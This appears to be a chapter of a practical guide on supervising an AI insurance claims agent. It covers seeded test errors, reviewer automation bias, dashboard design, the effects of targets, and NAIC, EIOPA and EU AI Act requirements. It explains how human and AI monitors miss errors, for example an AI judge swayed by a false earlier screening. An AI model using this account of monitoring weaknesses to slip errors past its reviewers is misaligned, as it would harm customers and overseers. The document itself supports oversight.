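The insurer should tell reviewers in advance that test cases exist, how many to expect and what it will do with the results. If it keeps the programme secret, a reviewer will eventually try to phone a plumber who was made up for a test case, and the team may conclude that the company is trying to trap them. After each decision on a test case, the software should show the reviewer the correct answer and the document that reveals it.

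If pay or discipline depends on the catch rate, reviewers have a reason to look for test cases instead of errors, warn each other about them and reject anything doubtful. The insurer can detect excessive rejection from the test cases where the agent's decision was correct. If reviewers start to change more of those decisions, their higher catch rate comes partly from rejecting more decisions in general. Reviewers may also mistake a strange but genuine claim for a test and give it less care, so they should have to decide every case as if it were real, with no button for marking it as a test.

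Seeding errors may be especially useful in a new reviewer's first weeks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later. A reviewer whose first 200 proposals are all correct has learned to trust the agent, much as the radiologists did after 10 correct suggestions.

### Changes to the review that may help

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the agent's answer is one of the better-supported ways to reduce over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the measures that research has found to help. It doesn't eliminate over-reliance, because the pathologists also made their own estimate first and still abandoned 38 correct judgements. It also adds a lot of review time. If each review takes 20 minutes instead of 12, the hypothetical insurer's 2,000 escalated claims need another 267 hours a month.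 The insurer could limit the method to proposed denials, where a mistake harms the customer most.

A cheaper change is to make the agent's work easier to check. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. A paragraph on why the policy excludes a leak may make the denial more persuasive without making it easier to check. If the agent shows the relevant sentence from the plumber's report next to the policy clause, with a link to the full report, the reviewer can compare the two in seconds. The reviewer still has to open the report sometimes, because the agent won't display an important sentence it overlooked.

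Correcting the agent should take no more effort than agreeing with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions from an AI system when a correction took extra work. In many claims systems, approval takes one click while a change requires a form and a written reason. Requiring reasons can therefore discourage the changes the insurer wants. An insurer that requires them should ask for a short one for approvals and changes alike, such as the page of the document that decided the claim. This would also leave evidence that the reviewer opened the document.

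The evidence for workload limits is weaker than one might expect. In the pathology study, automation bias occurred about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, but under time pressure participants' estimates were further from the truth when it occurred. A limit still makes sense for claims, because a reviewer with 20 seconds cannot open the documents. The case for rotation rests mainly on the old vigilance experiments, and it isn't clear that a result about watching a dial applies to reading varied files. Regular breaks and a mix of tasks cost little, so the insurer can try them without strong evidence.

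An independent second review could raise the catch rate considerably. If two reviewers each catch 37.5% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss about 39% of errors (0.625 × 0.625), so together they will catch 61%. The gain will probably be smaller in practice, because both reviewers read the same persuasive explanation and will tend to miss the same errors. It also shrinks if the second reviewer can see the first reviewer's decision.

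An AI system used as the second reviewer has the same weakness. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict even though the judge could inspect the evidence. Suppressing the influence of such claims also removed some helpful corrections, so telling the system to ignore earlier opinions may cause other errors. As in the monthly sample, the second reviewer, human or AI, should not see the first verdict.

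Most of this evidence comes from hospitals and online experiments, so the insurer should test a change on its own claims before paying for it everywhere. It could randomly assign escalated claims, including the seeded ones, to the old or new review process. It needs about 80 seeded errors in each group to have a good chance of detecting an increase in the catch rate from 60% to 80%. At 50 seeded errors a month across both groups, that takes a little over three months.

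## Dashboards and reports for staff, boards and regulators

The hypothetical insurer now has denial charts, error rates, complaint counts and results from seeded errors, which is more than anyone can use at once. It builds each dashboard or report around a decision that its reader can make. A supervisor looking for the most urgent claim does not need last month's error rate, and a director can do little about a slow document tool.

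### Three views for three decisions

| | Shift supervisor | Claims or compliance manager | Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which claims to review next, and whether to call for help | Whether to change the agent's authority or start a look-back review | Whether the agent keeps its authority, and how much to spend on supervising it |
| Measures | Claims waiting; age of the oldest; unsafe homes not yet reviewed; claims within two days of a legal deadline; hours of work per reviewer on shift; failed tool calls in the past hour; unconfirmed alerts | Actual and expected denials; error rate for payments; error rate for denials; overpayments; underpayments; late decisions; complaints per 1,000 decisions; share of seeded errors caught | Wrong payments; wrong denials; errors of severity 3 or 4; money still owed to customers; breaches of legal duties; share of seeded errors caught; faults open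 for more than 30 days |
| Refresh | Every five minutes | Daily, but monthly for error rates and seeded errors | Quarterly, and at once if somebody stops the agent |
| Path to a case | List of claims, then the decision record | Clause, state or agent version, then the list of claims, decision record and trace | A few case files without names; internal audit can fetch others |

Being able to open individual cases from a dashboard matters as much as the measures it shows. In the June incident, the quality lead found the fault because she could group a week's denials by clause and open 20 of them. If her screen had shown only the denial rate, she would have had to ask an engineer for the list and wait. Each list should also match the number above it. If the screen shows 16 wrong denials but the list contains 14, someone has to find the missing two.

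Directors should read a few customers' files but do not need live access to them. The compliance officer should pick the files at random from the reviewed claims and add every severity 4 error. If the head of claims picks them, the board may read mostly about successes.

Next to each measure, the insurer should record the last action someone took because of it. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, told state regulators in August 2026 that a dashboard that never leads to any change is weak evidence, according to minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). For models that score or predict, he would look for a changed threshold, a restriction on the model's use or extra human review. He said more concrete evidence is needed for agents, such as tests of their permissions and a way to stop them and return to a safe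 state. This was his own view of good practice, and AM Best has no formal method for assessing it.

### A monthly panel with its denominators

The claims manager's panel for the meeting on 15 April could look like this:

| Measure | Count | Rate | 95% interval | Decisions from | Counted up to | Agent version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims decided by the agent alone | 8,000 of 10,000 | 80% | Full count | March | 31 March | 3.2 |
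| Wrong payments | 4 of 200 reviewed, from 7,200 | 2% | 0.8% to 5.0% | March | 10 April | 3.2 |
| Wrong denials | 16 of 200 reviewed, from 800 | 8% | 5.0% to 12.6% | March | 10 April | 3.2 |
| Wrong autonomous decisions, weighted | 20 of 400 reviewed, from 8,000 | 2.6% | 0.8% to 4.4% | March | 10 April | 3.2 |
| Overrides of escalated claims | 60 of 2,000 | 3% | Full count | March | 10 April | 3.2 |
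| Late decisions on escalated claims | 30 of 2,000 | 1.5% | Full count | February | 31 March | 3.1 |
| Denials reversed on appeal | 20 of 800 | 2.5% | Full count | December | 31 March | 3.1 |
| Autonomous decisions without a trace | 60 of 8,000 | 0.75% | Full count | March | 31 March | 3.2 |

The payment and denial intervals use Wilson's method, so the denial interval differs slightly from the rougher 4% to 12% given earlier.

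A manager who reads only the overall error rate of 2.6% may think that the agent is doing well. But the agent gets about one denial in twelve wrong, which is roughly 64 customers a month, and the average hides this because nine decisions in ten are payments. The average can even improve while denials get worse. Suppose that next month the error rate falls from 2% to 1.5% for payments and rises from 8% to 11% for denials:

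0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 11% = 2.45%

The overall rate has gone down, but 24 more customers have lost money they were owed. The insurer should show payments and denials first and put the weighted average below them, or leave it out.

Coloured lights cause a similar problem. If the insurer's limit for wrong payments is 3%, a measured rate of 2% turns the light green, but the interval reaches 5%, so the true rate could easily be over the limit. The insurer could show green only when the whole interval is below the limit, and grey when the interval includes the limit. At an error rate of 2%, a green light would require about 1,100 reviewed payments, which would take between five and six months to sample. Managers may dislike a panel that stays grey for that long, but it correctly shows that too few payments have been reviewed to tell whether the error rate is below the limit.

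Customers need time to dispute a decision, so the appeals concern December's denials, which version 3.1 made. If the panel showed only "April", a manager might attribute the result to version 3.2. The version number should also identify the whole set-up, including the prompt, the tools and the agent's permissions. Imsirovic made the same point when he told the regulators that approving a model may differ from approving its deployment.

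### What happens when managers have targets

A measure usually becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for improving it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart.

If the head of claims gets a bonus for raising the share of claims the agent decides alone from 80% to 85%, the easiest way to earn it is to loosen the escalation rules so that the agent keeps another 500 claims a month. If 8% of its proposals on those claims are wrong, as among escalated claims in general, 40 customers a month will get a wrong decision. Reviewers would have caught at most 15 of those errors, so the change adds at most 15 wrong decisions and saves 100 hours of review. That might be worthwhile if the reviewers spent those hours on denials, but the bonus depends only on the share, so the head of claims has no reason to find out. The share can also rise without any change in the agent's work,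 for example if the insurer starts to count abandoned claims as completed by the agent.

Handling time has the same weakness. Suppose 300 claims a month arrive without a repair report, and asking for one takes five days. If the agent instead denies these claims within a minute, the average handling time for all 10,000 claims falls by about three and a half hours. If half of the 300 claims are valid, 150 customers are wrongly refused. Some will send the report later, and if the software opens a new claim for each of them, the handling time will not include the earlier delay. The insurer should include reopened claims when it measures the time from first notice to decision, and show the result next to the error rate for denials.

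Making the error rate a target doesn't solve this, because reviewers decide what counts as an error. If a sample of 200 payments has 4 clear errors and 6 doubtful files, counting the doubtful files as errors could raise the overall error rate from 2.6% to 5.3%. A reviewer whose boss's bonus depends on the rate will feel some pressure to let them pass.

For this reason, the hypothetical insurer's error reviewers report to the compliance officer, who has no target for automation or speed. The head of claims gets the results at the same time and may dispute a verdict but cannot change it. Reviewers who leave the claims department gradually become less familiar with repair prices and new policy wordings, so the insurer could rotate experienced handlers through the team for six months each and have the compliance officer write their appraisals for that period. A small company without enough staff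 to do this could pay an outside adjuster to check some of the files.

### The NAIC's bulletin and AI Risk Evaluation Supplement

US regulators have begun to ask for much of the same information. In December 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. Under it, insurers should have a written programme for governing, testing and documenting their own and their suppliers' AI systems. About 24 states have adopted the bulletin, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus*. Hilton (2026) writes in *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* that the bulletin "carries no authority". The NAIC holds that existing insurance law applies whether a person, an algorithm or a supplier makes the decision.

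Twelve states began to pilot the Supplement, the NAIC's questionnaire for examiners, in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some used it in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it to insurers as a separate questionnaire. The NAIC revised the text several times during the year. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes the latest changes to its four exhibits:

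| Exhibit | What the insurer provides | Main changes in version 7.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems and models in each area, such as claims, and what they do | An insurer with its own inventory can first ask the examiner whether that is enough |
| B | Its AI programme, including the board's role, suppliers and complaints | The checklist no longer requires a detailed list of experts |
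| C | Versions, limits, tests and monitoring of high-risk models | The NAIC dropped a separate question on agents and one on testing for proxies |
| D | The data that the models use | It covers only high-risk models |

Several questions in an earlier NAIC draft concern monitoring. In Exhibit B, the insurer describes how often it reports to the board. For systems that directly affect consumers, it states whether a person is involved, explains how it finds and resolves errors, and states whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. It also has to cite the document and page that cover how it identifies, tracks and addresses complaints resulting from AI. In Exhibit C, it explains how it monitors each high-risk model for drift and loss of accuracy, and gives the date of the last test.

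Version 7.0 adds a question about which changes lead the insurer to reapprove or retest a model. Before June, the hypothetical insurer would have listed a new model or prompt. Since June, it would also list a new policy wording. Examiners may ask how the insurer learns of changes to a supplier's model and of incidents involving it.

Version 7.0 also has guidance on human review, which is especially relevant to agents. Examiners should consider whether reviewers have real authority to change or escalate a decision, whether they do so and document it, and whether they have the experience and qualifications to judge the tool's work. Examiners should also ask whether the review process is designed to support effective oversight, with evidence such as override and escalation rates.

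The guidance on authority and competence is sensible, but an override rate alone does not show how many errors reviewers catch. An insurer should give examiners both the override rate and the result of an independent re-review. An examiner who receives only the override rate should ask for the re-review result.

The working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's meeting in Texas from 14 to 17 November 2026. There seems to be no public report of the outcome yet, so it is safest to treat version 7.0 as a draft. States would not have to use it even if the NAIC adopted it.

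### Objections from insurers and consumer advocates

*NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, 2025) reports a joint letter in which insurance trade groups called the pilot voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies. The groups also objected that the pilot had no fixed length and that regulators could apparently penalise a company for what they found. They wanted regulators to use the answers only to improve the questionnaire, but the NAIC's pilot plan (NAIC, 2026) notes that states can still take additional regulatory steps on AI.

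The second complaint was about scope and workload. *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0*, a letter by Gyger, Leifer and Bayerle (2025) for the American Council of Life Insurers, argued that one questionnaire could not serve both examinations of how insurers treat customers and examinations of their finances. The letter proposed that regulators start with Exhibit A alone, and asked them to remove Exhibit D because filling it in by hand would be too burdensome. The NAIC kept Exhibit D but narrowed it. Insurers still object that the definition of an adverse effect on consumers could include lawful actions, such as raising a premium, and think the questions about office AI assistants go too far.

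Some of this is reasonable, since listing every data source for every harmless model would take weeks and help nobody. But version 7.0 may go too far in letting regulators leave rule-based systems and fixed formulas out of the Supplement, on the grounds that rate filings already give them enough oversight. Rate filings cover prices and not programs that pick out claims for denial by a fixed rule, such as Cigna's PxDx. The exclusion is optional, so examiners who look at claims should probably not use it.

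Consumer advocates think the NAIC has done too little. Birny Birnbaum of the Center for Economic Justice told Hilton (2025), in *Switching Sides*, that the model bulletin was "devoid of any actual guidance" and consisted mainly of instructions to obey the law. He wanted rules on proxy discrimination, in which a neutral fact such as a credit record stands in for race or another protected characteristic. Kathleen Birrane, who led the drafting as Maryland's insurance commissioner, replied that regulators disagreed about the concept and would not have adopted a bulletin that addressed it. Exhibit C no longer includes the proxy question that industry groups had opposed.

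Hilton reports that Eric Ellsworth of Consumers' Checkbook, a consumer organisation, told regulators that insurers need a clear process for passing cases a model cannot handle back to a person. Without one, customers face what Ellsworth called a "nobody's home problem". An insurer can check for this by counting escalated claims that no named person has accepted after one working day.

### EIOPA's opinion on AI in insurance

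The equivalent EU guidance comes from the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national insurance supervisors. Its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management*, published in August 2025, covers insurance uses that the EU AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk, which normally include a household claims agent. The opinion explains how supervisors should apply existing law on insurers' governance, treatment of customers and the resilience of their computer systems, and creates no new duties.

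EIOPA wants controls to match the risk, so an insurer should first consider how many customers the system affects, how independently it acts and what harm it could do. The insurer should then keep records of its data and methods so that others can trace and reproduce results. An insurer often cannot reproduce a language model's answer, but an auditor with a full trace can at least follow what the agent did.

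EIOPA expects insurers to choose performance measures that suit the use, including fairness measures where relevant, and to keep checking accuracy after launch. The board remains responsible for the system, and staff who oversee it need suitable training. Compliance and internal audit also have roles. Customers need a way to complain and get a wrong outcome corrected. EIOPA's opinion sets no tolerated error rate, so European insurers have to set and defend their own limits.

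### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that assesses risks or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It does not include household, car or pet insurance, or claims handling as such. The list also covers other systems an insurer might use, such as software that infers customers' emotions from their voices and AI that monitors and evaluates employees' performance. If the hypothetical insurer had an AI system score its human reviewers, the Act's strictest duties could apply to that system but not to the claims agent.

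The duties depend on whether a company is the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and puts its own name on it, or the deployer, which uses it. An insurer that builds its own pricing model is both. The main duties for monitoring are:

- **Logs:** The system must record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law requires something different.
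- **Human oversight:** The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The deployer must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- **Monitoring:** The provider must collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life. The deployer must monitor it in use and suspend it if it presents a serious risk. An insurer can meet this monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.
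- **Serious incidents:** These include serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A deployer must inform the provider immediately, then the authorities. The provider generally has up to 15 days after learning of the incident to report it, or 10 if somebody has died.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as life and health insurance pricing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

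### Duties that bind today and evidence to keep

In the US, the binding rules are mostly ordinary insurance rules. State claims law applies to an agent's decisions, and regulators can demand records under their existing examination powers. The Supplement adds questions but does not impose new duties. Some states have gone further, including Colorado, which has a governance rule for certain lines of insurance. California will require insurers to assess how AI, climate risks and cyber risks could affect their finances, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026). This requirement gives boards there another reason to ask for these figures.

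In the EU, insurers already have to follow the laws on which EIOPA based its opinion. Data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. Where an insurer may make such decisions because a contract requires them, the customer can ask for a person to intervene and can contest the result. If the hypothetical insurer operated in the EU, it would therefore need to make a human reviewer available for any of its 800 monthly denials, even though its agent is not high-risk.

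An examiner who wants to know whether the controls work will need more than written policies. Imsirovic said that when insurers describe their governance to him, they most often say a human is in the loop, usually in conversation and with little documentation. He would ask for an example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* adds that regulators are looking at performance monitoring and a system's change history.

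The hypothetical insurer could answer most of these requests with the file on its June incident. The file contains the alert, the traces the quality lead read, the order that restricted the agent, the list of affected claims, proof of the repayments and the results of the restart test. It also contains evidence against the company, including the release test that missed the fault and the five claims human reviewers got wrong. The insurer should keep those records, because an examiner who compares the list of claims with the payments will find the errors anyway.
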